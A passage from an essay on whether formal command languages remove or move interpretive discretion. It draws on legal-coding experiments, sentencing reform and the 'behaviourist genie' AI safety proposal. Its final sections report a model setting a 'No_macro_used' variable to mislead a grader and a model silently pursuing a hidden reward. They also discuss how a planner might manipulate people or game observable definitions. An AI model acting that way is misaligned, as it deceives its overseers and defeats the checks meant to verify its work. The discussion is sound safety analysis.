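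Two remedies reduced disagreement among the models. One was to tell every model to use the same reading strategy, such as sticking closely to the text or following the rule's purpose. For the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest without such an instruction. The strategies helped unevenly, and only a few reduced disagreement over the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other remedy was to reword the rules. A model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that produced the most agreement when a single judging model applied 12 different strategies in turn. On a scale where 0 means complete agreement, "minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.41. The reworded rule, which told the model to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", scored 0.03. This level of agreement is close to what a controlled language achieves. But the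 researchers acknowledge that more agreement doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author wanted. The process favors any wording that interpreters agree on, even if it contradicts the author's intent. For one rule, the rewording changed whether a response must oppose torture or merely not condone it.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, offer a way to measure discretion itself. Theirs is the study of annotators that Razeghi relies on. For each pair of chatbot answers, they ask which one each of 21 principles favours. There are three possible results:

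- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other. The principles then settle the matter.
- *Conflict*: some principles favour one answer and some the other, so the annotator has to rank the principles.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer, so the annotator's choice has no basis in the principles at all.

In two widely used datasets, the principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs of answers. Where the principles agreed on the better answer, human annotators chose the other one 29 percent of the time in one dataset and 14 percent in the other, which Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary discretion. Models trained to predict human preferences ranked 14 to 21 percent of the pairs of conflicting principles differently from the annotators. Chat models trained using those predictors differed on 44 to 71 percent. The models were small and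 are now old, but the result suggests that a translator trained on human choices won't necessarily acquire the priorities behind them.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the measurement. They used GPT-4o to determine which answer each principle favoured, which itself requires interpretation. When they tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, mostly because it was being compared with its own judgements. Nobody has yet applied the method systematically to translators, but the LTLGuard figures are a rough start. Of 36 sentences, the model matched the expert on 18, gave another reasonable reading on five and made errors on 13. A fuller study would use many ambiguous commands and record which reading each model tends to produce.

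### Inspecting, comparing and asking

Defenders of the arrangement can say that a translator's choice is easier to correct than a gatekeeper's. People can inspect the translation before the machine acts on it, compare it with other translations, or have the system ask them what they meant.

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built Astrogator, a system for checking model-written programs in Ansible, a language for setting up large numbers of computers. Astrogator places a query between the user's request and the program, written in a formal language that looks much like English. The user inspects the query and confirms that it is what they want, and a verifier then checks the model's program against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier approved 83 percent of the correct programs and caught 92 percent of the incorrect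 ones.

This lets people read the controlled language instead of writing it, which suits them better because they are much worse at writing formal sentences than at reading them. With the query, users also don't have to find faults such as one the researchers saw in a program for setting a variable called "key". The program searched for lines beginning with those letters, so it could also have overwritten a variable called "keys". Few users would notice that in the code, and verification doesn't depend on their noticing it.

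But Astrogator can only check a program against the query. Councilman and colleagues describe the user's intent as a set of acceptable programs that nobody can test directly, since it exists only in the user's mind. Their formal argument assumes an ideal translator that turns the request into the query that best matches it. Even with such a translator, a request to create a file at a certain location doesn't specify the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. Any program that creates the file would satisfy the query, so those details are left to the model that writes the program. The user also still has to confirm the query, and the capture-the-flag players did badly at that task.

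Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a lighter inspection in which the model explains how each part of the formula matches the request. They found these explanations helpful for difficult formulas, but they are specialists and didn't test whether anyone else could use the explanations to catch a mistake. A model that has misread the request may well give a fluent explanation of the wrong formula.

Comparing several translations helps if at least one is right. In Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment, four of the six models produced no correct formula for the override requirement in five attempts. A user who compared those attempts could have found differences between them without seeing the prohibition they wanted. Asking a model to list a command's possible readings has a similar limit. When Fushimi and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list every reading of their five ambiguous commands, it found 11 out of 14.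 It missed both readings of the command to reach B and then C while avoiding A, in one case because its version had the robot start avoiding A only on arrival at C.

A more demanding check compares what follows from a translation with what ought to follow from the original. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, have a language model propose consequences that would distinguish the intended statement from likely distortions, such as one with a missing condition. They then use Lean to test which of these the translation implies, and which statements imply the translation. For the gate, one such consequence would be that the gate opens when the guard sees the inspector, which does not follow from c W s₂. On the researchers' own collection of altered statements, the method caught 90 percent of the faulty ones, compared with 63 percent for a language model acting as judge. The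 method still depends on interpretation, because a model has to decide which consequences the original statement should have, but it makes that interpretation much easier to examine.

The best evidence for asking the user comes from TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and colleagues developed. TiCoder has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they behave differently. The user then sees a concrete result and says whether it is right. For "Find the shared elements from two lists", the user might see [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the result [2, 2]. If they answer "No", TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent, and the developers found the task less taxing.

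The study had only fifteen participants, who solved short benchmark problems, but its result fits the LTL experiments, in which people did best when they judged a single situation. TiCoder never asks users to approve a general rule, and it asks questions only where the answer makes a difference. Lahiri notes that generating enough different candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs.

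Some texts leave a translator few questions to ask. 3DGen, another system Lahiri helped build, uses several cooperating AI agents to turn the written standards for internet protocols into a specialised formal language. The agents use automatically generated tests to find where to revise. A verified compiler then produces a parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data, and guarantees that it matches the formal text and is free of memory errors. Lahiri reports parsers for 20 standard formats. People write these standards so that strangers can build compatible software without talking to each other, so they have already removed many alternative readings, whereas no one has done this for an order to a gatekeeper.

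Asking the user also assumes that the user has an answer. TiCoder lets people reply "Undef" as well as "Yes" and "No", presumably for cases where they have no requirement. Someone who never thought about repeated elements, or about what the gate should do when the guard goes home ill, could truthfully reply "Undef". The program still has to do something in those cases, and the model that wrote it then determines what.

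## Whether the total shrinks: tests from coded law and sentencing rules

Designers, writers and translators can all make choices that a listener would otherwise have made, but the total number of choices may still shrink. Two kinds of research come close to testing whether it does. In one, several people separately turn the same legal text into code. The other compares what prosecutors did before and after a US state restricted how its judges could sentence.

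### What each answer predicts

Suppose an inspector carrying a scanner walks up to each of ten identical gates, whose gatekeepers have all heard the gate command. Seven gatekeepers open their gates and three don't, so 21 of the 45 possible pairs of gatekeepers, or 47 percent, disagree. Now suppose controllers operate the gates instead, and ten people who have heard the same command each write it in a formal language for one controller. The controllers have nothing to interpret, so any disagreement among the gates comes from the writers.

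If the formal language removes discretion, nearly all the gates should now do the same thing. If it only moves discretion to the writers, the gates should differ about as often as before. With nine gates open and one shut, 20 percent of pairs would differ, so total discretion would have shrunk and the remainder would have moved to the writers.

In practice, a company would probably install one writer's formula at all ten gates. The gates would then all give the same result for the same case, but another writer's formula might have given a different result at every gate. Consistency between machines is therefore weak evidence for the removal view. A better test is whether a different person encoding the same text would get the same results.

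People can disagree in this test because one of them made an error, as many students did in the LTL experiments, so somebody has to judge which results a sensible reading could support. Showing that discretion moved to someone who already had some also requires a baseline, because a prosecutor who bargains over charges after a sentencing reform may have bargained just as much before it.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

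A speed limit looks like the easiest kind of law to encode, since enforcing it means comparing two numbers. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay and colleagues had 52 programmers each write software to enforce one. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They received a file of realistic speed limits and speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and had two weeks to finish.

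The researchers told one group of programmers to apply "the letter of the law" and another to apply its intent. A third group received a written specification, checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer, and a spoken briefing on it. All the programs processed the same hour-long commute. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that their output ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor sample above the speed limit.

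For example, suppose the limit is 30 miles an hour and the sensor records speeds of 29, 31, 32, 29, 36, 37 and 30.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each sample above 30 | 4 |
| Each unbroken run of samples above 30 | 2 |
| Each unbroken run of samples above 35 | 1 |
| Each sample above 40 | 0 |

The speed limit doesn't define what counts as one offence. An officer with a speed gun rarely had to decide, because the gun measured a driver's speed at one moment. The programmers had to decide because they were working with continuous data, so automation can add choices as well as remove or move them.

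Police used to make the other choice in the table, how much speeding to tolerate, and they usually allow 5 to 10 miles an hour over the limit. A program can include such a margin only if somebody picks a number. The margin matters even for careful drivers, because hills pushed the test car over the limit when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit.

Shay and colleagues found that the specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them. We would expect this if most of the choices had moved to the people who wrote and checked the specification, while the programmers kept a few. But the full range of results somewhat exaggerates how much the programmers disagreed, because the researchers gave the groups different instructions. The programmers also had no legal training.

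Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their programs. All but one said no, and the one who said yes wanted a back door for herself. The programmers had followed their instructions and still produced enforcement they would not have chosen.

### Agreement on words and agreement on rules

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, tested people who did have legal training. Three research assistants separately translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. In the first week, they could not talk to each other and encoded four sections on fair dealing, which lets people use a work without permission for purposes such as study, criticism, parody or news reporting.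 They began the second week by agreeing on a list of key terms in a two-hour meeting, then separately encoded three other sections on what copyright is, which works have it and what infringes it.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a similar experiment with two groups of four students in Dhaka. The researchers taught them a fixed procedure. The students first built terms from grammatical patterns such as subject, predicate and object, so that "copyright subsists in the work" became a single term. They then identified obligations and permissions, put each provision into if-then form, and wrote it in the logic that Witt and colleagues had used. The groups encoded the three general sections while the researchers monitored them, then worked independently on the fair dealing sections and one other section.

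Both studies measured how much the encodings had in common, first on the text as submitted and again after researchers had reconciled differences in wording by hand.

| | Witt and colleagues: no agreed terms | Witt and colleagues: agreed terms | 2025 study: independent | 2025 study: monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% | 47% | 89% |
| Shared terms, reconciled | 40% | 85% | 58% | 98% |
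| Shared rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| Shared rules, reconciled | 17% | 39% | 38% | 97% |

Agreeing on a vocabulary did far less to align the three coders' rules than their terms. They chose their key terms together, but shared only 1 percent of their rules as submitted and 39 percent after reconciliation. Evidently, people can combine the words of a fixed vocabulary in many ways.

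Even these improvements may be partly due to the choice of provisions. In both experiments, the coders worked mostly on fair dealing without help, and on the same three general sections with help. Whether a use is "fair" depends heavily on the case, so the fair dealing sections may be harder for coders to encode in the same way. Witt and colleagues warn that their two weeks are not directly comparable. Three coders is also a very small sample.

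The near-perfect agreement in the 2025 study came while the researchers were monitoring the students. If the researchers steered them towards particular encodings, some of the choices moved from the students to the researchers. Some of the later disagreement was error, since the paper reports that students misunderstood provisions or failed to separate a rule's conditions from its consequences.

A larger problem is that the measure compares the coders' code rather than the results it would produce. For the section on research and study, one of Witt and colleagues' coders used a single term covering both, while another used eight terms for the ways a work can relate to a course. The measure counts this as disagreement, although the two encodings might treat most real cases alike.

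A difference that looks like style can change a result. One provision gives copyright owners an exclusive right over the commercial rental of sound recordings of certain works, "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule with the condition that the work is not a computer program. Another wrote a general rule and a separate exception that overrides it for computer programs. Witt and colleagues call both approaches technically sound, and they give the same result whenever the type of work is known. But in this logic, a rule applies only once all its conditions have been established. If it has not been established whether the work is a computer program, the first coder's rule does not apply and gives the owner no right. The second coder's exception does not apply either, so the general rule gives the owner the right. The coders have made different choices about who has to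 prove what type of work it is, perhaps without realising it.

Running the encodings on cases would expose such differences. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for legal coding. The coder writes down what they would decide in a scenario, runs the code on it, and reviews the encoding if the answers differ. The paper also recommends a shared glossary, because different coders will choose different terms for the same thing. Its example of a hidden assumption comes from a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder may assume that a person in a wheelchair doesn't run, but the software won't make that exclusion unless somebody writes it down.

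If several coders' programs gave the same answers on a large set of cases, including awkward ones, that would be much better evidence that coding removes interpretive discretion than shared vocabulary is. It would still cover only the cases somebody had thought of. Witt and colleagues conclude that legal research can resolve many differences between coders before anyone uses the code, but not factual indeterminacy, which no one can overcome in advance. Their project had coders put an asterisk in the description of any term that would need human interpretation. The asterisk leaves the choice with whoever applies the rule but makes it visible.

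### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

Coders can agree with each other and still get the law wrong. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a tool that tells ordinary people how the excerpt applies to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student as the legal expert. The researchers chose a statute with both clear-cut and open-ended elements and recorded more than 100 hours of work.

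Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, even when the team included a legal expert, and they tended to make the law look stricter than it is. The legal experts and computer scientists approached the text differently and had no good way of combining their approaches. Participants failed to recognise the errors in their tools, and the computer scientists especially were too confident that the tools would be useful.

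Whether the total shrinks depends partly on the direction of the coders' errors. These errors tended towards harshness, whereas random mistakes would have made some tools too lenient as well. A likely reason is that a firm threshold is easier to program than a judgement about someone's circumstances, so coders drop the flexible parts of a law first. A debtor who follows the tool's advice and never files for bankruptcy will not meet a judge who could have weighed those circumstances. Discretion has then shrunk, but only because the coders replaced the law with a stricter one. The Dutch speeding fines of 1990 had a similar effect, except that legislators had approved that change.

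Software can also insert rules that nobody enacted. Escher and colleagues cite a benefits system in Colorado that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term that appeared in no legal text or administrative guidance.

Short timelines and the use of law students instead of practising bankruptcy lawyers probably contributed to the teams' poor results. Escher and colleagues reply that much real legal software is built under similar conditions. The results are evidence against the common advice that adding a lawyer to a team will fix the translation, at least when the lawyer and the programmer have not been taught to work together. They are weaker evidence about what a long project with independent testing could achieve.

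### Whether curbing judges empowered prosecutors

Criminologists use the term "hydraulic effect" for the idea that discretion moves but never shrinks, by analogy with connected pistons, where pushing one down makes another rise. The standard example is sentencing reform. A state that wants similar offenders to get similar sentences can restrict its judges, but prosecutors still decide what to charge and what to offer in return for a guilty plea. On the hydraulic view, the disparities that judges used to cause will reappear in prosecutors' decisions.

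Miethe (1987), in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, observed that most researchers had assumed this effect without testing it. Minnesota offered a good test. Many sentencing guidelines elsewhere were voluntary and based on average past sentences, so they were unlikely to displace judges' discretion. Minnesota's, which took effect in May 1980, allowed only a narrow range of sentence lengths and also regulated whether an offender went to prison at all. They based sentences on the seriousness of the offence of conviction and the offender's criminal record, and explicitly excluded all other factors. No statewide guidelines restricted prosecutors, who could influence the seriousness of the offence of conviction by reducing or dropping charges.

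Miethe derived three predictions from the hydraulic view. Plea bargaining would become more common. An offender's sex, race, marital status and employment would have more influence on charges and bargains. Both changes would be larger in the second period under the guidelines than in the first, because people take time to adapt.

The samples came from eight counties that handled over 60 percent of the state's felony cases. In the table, the 1980 figures cover the first 18 months under the guidelines, and the 1982 figures cover the next 12.

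| | 1978 | 1980 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted felons in the sample | 1,273 | 1,369 | 1,738 |
| Average severity of the initial charge (scale of 1 to 10) | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.97 |
| Prosecutor dismissed a charge in a plea deal | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| Prosecutor reduced a charge in a plea deal | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Plea deal on the sentence | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Any plea bargain | 76% | 65% | 75% |

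Plea bargaining was no more common after the reform than before it. Miethe also used regression analysis to test which facts about a case or an offender predicted the charges and bargains. The factors that predicted the severity of the initial charge had not changed significantly overall, although the gap between men and women had grown. For dismissed and reduced charges, the changes mostly involved the effects of the offence and the county, with little sign that social background mattered more. Sentence deals were a partial exception, because the influence of offenders' backgrounds on them did change. Miethe found few differences between the first and second guideline periods.

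After the reform, prosecutors were about three times as likely to reduce a charge when the guidelines would otherwise have called for prison. The same pattern already existed in 1978, before the reform, among offenders whom the later guidelines would have sent to prison. Without that baseline, readers might have concluded that prosecutors were using their new power to keep people out of prison.

Miethe's evidence shows that displacement is not inevitable. It is weaker evidence that total discretion shrank, because Miethe tested for social bias, not for the amount of discretion. Differences in treatment between counties, which the reform was meant to reduce, grew considerably. Other things being equal, offenders prosecuted in Ramsey County, which includes St Paul, were about 14 percentage points more likely to have a charge dismissed in 1978 than those in the six counties outside the Twin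 Cities. By 1982 the gap was 37 points. Some of this variation may reflect local plea-bargaining policies, which the bigger urban offices were more likely to have put in writing, rather than the decisions of individual prosecutors.

The study also measured how prosecutors used their discretion, but the importance of a decision can change even when people keep making it the same way. Before 1980, a judge who thought a plea deal too generous could often make up for it in the sentence. The guidelines left the judge much less room to do so, so a prosecutor who dropped charges as often as before had more control over the outcome. A companion evaluation that followed the Minnesota guidelines for longer found that their gains had diminished by 1984.

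Miethe suggests three reasons why prosecutors did not simply take over the judges' discretion: they still had to follow the rules of evidence, they had to work every day with the same judges and defence lawyers, and they may have expected controls on their own decisions to come next. Discretion can move only to someone who is free to use it and has some reason to.

In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) worry that automation will eliminate discretion, which is the opposite of the hydraulic theorists' concern. The group includes the researchers behind the speed-limit experiment. They divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that a government that automates one of these should deliberately preserve human judgement in the others. This is a recommendation, not a finding, but it makes sense only if discretion can disappear,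 because discretion that always reappeared elsewhere would not need preserving.

### Where sentencing stops resembling a command language

Sentencing guidelines limit how much punishment follows from a conviction, whereas a grammar picks one reading of a sentence. Prosecutors also have their own aims, which may conflict with the judge's, while the person who writes a gate command usually just wants the gate to do what they intend. Miethe's samples contained only convicted felons, so they could not show whether prosecutors had started letting more people off entirely.

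A listener's discretion often exists only because the speaker left something out. Someone who says "the guard sees the inspector with the scanner" normally knows who has the scanner, but the listener has to choose between readings because the sentence leaves this out. If a controlled language rejects the sentence and the speaker rephrases it with "the inspector who carries the scanner", the listener loses that discretion and the speaker doesn't gain any, because the speaker is only reporting what they already knew.

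This gives a fairly simple way to tell whether a choice was removed or moved. If the person giving the order already had an answer and using the language made them state it, the choice was removed. If they had no answer and a designer, writer or translator supplied one, the choice moved. If they had an answer but a default rule overrode it without their noticing, the designer's choice prevailed and the result is also an error. In the gate example, the speaker will usually have an answer about the scanner, and using the language will make them state it, so that choice is removed. The choice of whether the gate must open after the sighting could be removed or moved, depending on whether the speaker had thought about it. The speaker almost certainly had no answer about what should happen when the guard goes home ill, so that choice moves.

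A researcher could tell these cases apart by interviewing the speaker before anyone writes the formula. The researcher would ask each question, accept "don't know" as an answer, and compare the answers with the finished formula. None of the legal coding experiments could do this, because the legislators who wrote the statutes were not available to interview.

### The price of deciding in advance

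Even when the total stays the same, it matters whether someone makes a choice early or late. Louis Kaplow analysed this in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a limit of 55 miles an hour, gets most of its content before anyone drives. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides whether a driver's speed was excessive. A rule usually takes more work to make, because somebody has to choose a suitable limit in advance, while a standard usually takes more work to apply, because drivers have to guess what it requires and courts have to decide. The case for a rule gets stronger the more often similar situations arise.

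A formula for the gate is like a rule, and a plain order to a gatekeeper is like a standard. Let R be the time it takes to write and check the formula, and S the time it takes to give and explain the plain order. Let r and s be the time that each arrival takes under the formula and the plain order. Over n arrivals, the formula saves time if R + nr is less than S + ns, which means:

- n > (R − S) / (s − r)

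Suppose the formula takes 480 minutes up front and the plain order takes 30. Each arrival then takes the gatekeeper 3 minutes of checking and thinking, but the controller only half a minute. The formula starts to save time after 180 arrivals, since (480 − 30) / (3 − 0.5) = 180.

This assumes the formula never gets a case wrong. If it shuts out a legitimate inspector once in every 50 arrivals, and sorting this out takes an hour, the average arrival takes 1.2 minutes longer. The break-even point rises to 450 / 1.3, or about 346 arrivals. If the mistake happens once in 20 arrivals, the average time under the formula is 3.5 minutes, compared with 3 for a gatekeeper who makes no such mistakes. The formula then never breaks even, and more arrivals only increase the time lost.

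A formula therefore works well at a busy gate where every day is much the same, but a quiet gate with unusual visitors is better left to a person. A controlled language is even more likely to reduce total discretion if many gates share its grammar, because its designers then settle the attachment rule once for all of them.

A language model that drafts formulas lowers R, which makes it worthwhile to decide rarer situations in advance. But cheaper computing can also make standards more practical. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that as computers get better at searching the law and predicting how it will apply, people can more easily find out what a standard requires, so its uncertainty is less of a disadvantage.

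The break-even formula reflects what the writer failed to foresee only through the error rate, which nobody knows when they write the rule.

### How mistakes spread, and who answers for them

Making a choice once instead of many times also changes the pattern of mistakes. Suppose each of 100 gatekeepers independently has a 10 percent chance of misunderstanding an order. On average ten gates will go wrong, and the number will rarely be far from ten. If one designer with the same 10 percent chance of error decides for all the gates, the average is still ten, but there is a 90 percent chance that no gate goes wrong and a 10 percent chance that every gate does. The two arrangements are about equally good when mistakes cause only small inconveniences, but most people would prefer the gatekeepers if the designer's mistake would keep every exit shut in an emergency.

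On the other hand, one shared decision is easier to check than many separate ones. A reviewer can read the specification before anyone uses it, as the computer scientist and the lawyer did for the speed-limit experiment, and the same budget pays for much more checking per decision.

That advantage depends on access to the code. Escher and colleagues point out that much legal software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it. The people it affects may not know what the law says, so they may not notice the software's errors. According to Robohub, the speed-limit researchers proposed that the code of enforcement systems be open to examination and that a committee set standards for these systems. They also warned against leaving the coding to contractors, because details that seemed minor turned out to need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules.

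Australia's "robodebt" system shows how widely a shared mistake can spread and how hard it can be to correct. The system matched data automatically to identify people whom the government had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. Witt and colleagues report that legal errors in the system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong debts. The government eventually reached a class action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. Because the same system had caused all the debts, people could challenge them together, which would have been much harder if individual officials had each made their own mistakes. But they did so only after the system had produced wrong debts on this scale, and the burden of contesting them fell on people who relied on benefits.

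When a police officer writes an unreasonable ticket, it is usually clear who is responsible. When a program issues one, the responsibility could lie with the legislature, the agency that bought the program, the author of the specification or the programmer who decided to count every sensor sample as a separate offence. Surden, who moderated the discussion of the speed-limit experiment, said that appealing against an automated decision should be as easy as making one. Surden's example was the software that removes YouTube videos for supposed copyright infringement, which often removes legitimate ones.

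## What this means for AI designed not to model minds

The builders of the behaviourist genie want to prevent it from modelling minds, and guessing what a speaker meant is close to doing that. It therefore matters a great deal whether the genie guesses the meaning or the speaker spells it out. For most other machines, the difference hardly matters as long as the result is right.

### What the restriction is for

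Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, named the proposal after psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided theories about what goes on inside people's heads. The Arbital entry lists other dangers besides manipulated programmers and sentient simulations. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of sentient simulations "mind crime".) An AI that reasons closely about a distant, hostile superintelligence might, roughly speaking, start responding to its threats. An AI that understands minds, including its own, can also redesign itself more easily.

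Yudkowsky expected a behaviourist genie to need most of the other safety work as well. The design was attractive because the AI could still do important things, whereas most restrictions that make an AI safer also make it useless.

He sketched two kinds of AI. The first, which might be able to modify itself, detects when a problem is about to involve a mind and hands that part to an approved type of model. The second cannot improve itself, and its builders know its algorithms and have shaped it to be bad at predicting people.

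The self-policing design would require a class of human models that are clearly not sentient and a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a person. It would also require a "nonperson predicate", a test that passes a computation only if it is certainly not a person. This test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider, have no loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to work. Finally, the restriction would have to survive any changes the AI made to itself.

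With the simpler design, human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI studied it. But Yudkowsky points out that the AI might try to open a new subject involving people once a second, which would give the monitors 86,400 requests a day.

Indirect modelling is a particular problem, because the entry counts modelling anything that humans partly affect as modelling humans. A gate controller that learns that most visitors arrive at nine is modelling something people cause. The approved class would presumably include a count of arrivals by hour and exclude a theory of why the inspector is late today, but Yudkowsky does not say where between them it would end.

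### Why orders strain the restriction

The gate command mentions two people and a mental event, since "the guard sees the inspector" describes what the guard perceives. It also has an unstated purpose. If a machine ignores purposes, its user has to anticipate everything that could go wrong.

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AIs by how much they understand about what users want. An AI at the bottom, when told to cure cancer, might propose plans that remove the cancer but kill the patient, so the user has to veto them. One level up, the AI knows what people generally care about, such as health, and can produce an acceptable plan after fewer questions. Higher levels add a model of the user's beliefs, then a psychological model that predicts the user's behavior.

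The bottom two levels are probably compatible with a behaviourist restriction. Designers can write a rule that gates must not close on bodies, and a machine can follow it without modelling anyone's thoughts. But the machine can't work out who has the scanner from general facts about what people care about.

Yudkowsky suggests an exception that would let the AI model its programmers' intentions, but not well enough to manipulate them. In principle, an AI could know what its programmers want without knowing which false stories they would believe, and *Language Models Model Us* argues that sustained deception needs a strong model of the listener's beliefs. In practice, an AI would learn both from much the same evidence. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, then safety researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that "human modelling is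 very close to human manipulation in design space". A small mistake in building one could therefore produce the other. The exception also covers only programmers, but the orders would often come from other people.

### When a person writes the formula

In the strictest arrangement, a person writes the formal sentence and the executor has no model of people. Every term about people then needs an observable definition. A badge list can stand in for "inspector" and a radio tag for "scanner". The guard can report a sighting by pressing a green button, so the executor doesn't have to infer what the guard has noticed.

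One of the commonest mistakes in the LTL experiments, confusing the strong until with the weak one, can undermine the restriction.

Software that designs controllers first works out in which states a machine can enforce a formula whatever everyone else does. *Robust Stutter Bisimulation for Abstraction and Controller Synthesis with Disturbance* (2022) adapts a standard procedure for this, and it treats the two versions of "until" differently:

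- For c W s, the software starts with all states and repeatedly strikes out those in which the machine can't keep the formula's conditions. A gate motor can always keep a closed gate closed, so no state with a closed gate drops out.
- For c U s, the software starts with the states in which a sighting is happening and repeatedly adds closed-gate states from which the machine can force its way into the set. The motor cannot force a sighting, so the software adds nothing and reports that the machine can't guarantee the order.

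A machine that can also send messages has more options, but whether a message leads to a sighting depends on how the inspector reacts. The planner can count "phone the inspector" as a step towards success only if it has a prediction about the inspector. Better predictions, such as whether the inspector answers the phone or whether a false report of a fault would bring them sooner, give it more ways to satisfy the formula. A one-letter mistake has therefore made it useful for the machine to learn about people. This is an argument from what the formula requires, not something researchers have observed a machine do.

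Observable definitions change what the machine aims for, but they don't remove the pressure to meet the definition in the easiest way. Under the badge definition, the machine needs a badge at the reader and a finger on a button. Fetching a spare badge may be easier than persuading an inspector to come. It takes less understanding of people, but it defeats the purpose of the order.

Engineers sometimes deal with such formulas by adding an assumption about the environment. For example, "If there is ever a sighting, keep the gate closed until then" is written F s → (c U s). This no longer requires the machine to produce an inspector, but it is true whenever no sighting ever happens, so a machine that could keep inspectors away for good would be free to leave the gate open. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) accepts an assumption only if the environment could make it true whatever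 the agent did. That condition would exclude the assumption F s for any machine able to block the road.

A more robust remedy is to plan for the worst case. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) treats the environment as an opponent that the controller cannot influence and that may always make the worst possible move. An executor that plans this way doesn't predict people, because it allows for anything they might do. This is about as crude as a model of a person can be, and it surely belongs in any approved class. The designer could then have the software reject every order that the machine cannot guarantee to carry out against such an opponent. It would reject four of the eight readings of the gate command, the ones that require a sighting.

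The drawback is that the machine can't accept any task that depends on cooperation. For example, it could carry a parcel to a door but could not promise to get a signature.

### When a separate translator models the speaker

In a less demanding arrangement, a language model interprets the order, using the site plans and any information it has about the speaker, and passes only the resulting formula to the executor. If the formula has to be one of the eight, it can carry at most three bits of information about the speaker, since 2³ = 8. A formula in a richer formal language would carry more, but far less than a transcript of the conversation, and people can inspect the formula.

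Kumar and Garrabrant give a reason to value an executor that knows little about people, using the example of an AI that designs a city's transport system. If the AI has no model of people and its design looks good to the engineers, that is fairly strong evidence that the design is good. If it can predict what engineers approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good. Similarly, a pupil's marks are weaker evidence of what the pupil knows if the pupil studied past exam papers instead of the subject. With a separate translator, engineers can still judge the executor's plans by how good they look, but they can't judge the translator's formulas that way.

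Feedback can destroy this advantage. If engineers train the executor on users' ratings of how well the gate worked, the executor improves by predicting what users will rate highly, including results with faults they won't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that some pressure of this kind is unavoidable, because engineers who reject visibly flawed designs and debug the system also select for flaws that are hard to see. But they think this pressure is weaker than when the system itself optimises against a model of human judgement, because it is applied much less often. On that view, engineers could tolerate occasional repairs but not training on thousands of ratings.

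Training the translator on approval has a similar effect. People in the capture-the-flag experiment readily approved specifications that could lose the game, so a translator trained this way can get approval for formulas that only look right. Because it also models the user, it may learn which faults that user misses.

There is some evidence that models in training represent whoever is judging them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe in words the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and another copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. In one training transcript, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions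 of its activations referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, though the model's visible output never mentioned this.

The descriptions often get details wrong, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check them by other means. In a simpler test, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a prompt containing code that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they altered the activations so that "reward" became "penalty", odd answers became much more common.

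If engineers train the translator and the executor together, the formulas might acquire meanings beyond their formal ones. For example, writing (c U s) ∨ G c instead of the equivalent c W s could come to signal that the user is in a hurry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. A simpler precaution for formulas is to rewrite each one in a standard form before the executor receives it.

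A good translator also makes its users careless. Arbital warns of a stage at which the AI is almost always right and people stop checking, even though its accuracy is only 99 percent rather than 99.999999 percent. If 1,000 gates each receive ten orders a day, 99 percent accuracy means 100 wrong formulas a day, while 99.999999 percent means about one every 27 years.

### Whether choosing the usual reading models a mind

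The builders could try to avoid the issue by making the translator very simple. It might count how often "with" phrases attach to the noun and how often to the verb, and always choose the more common reading.

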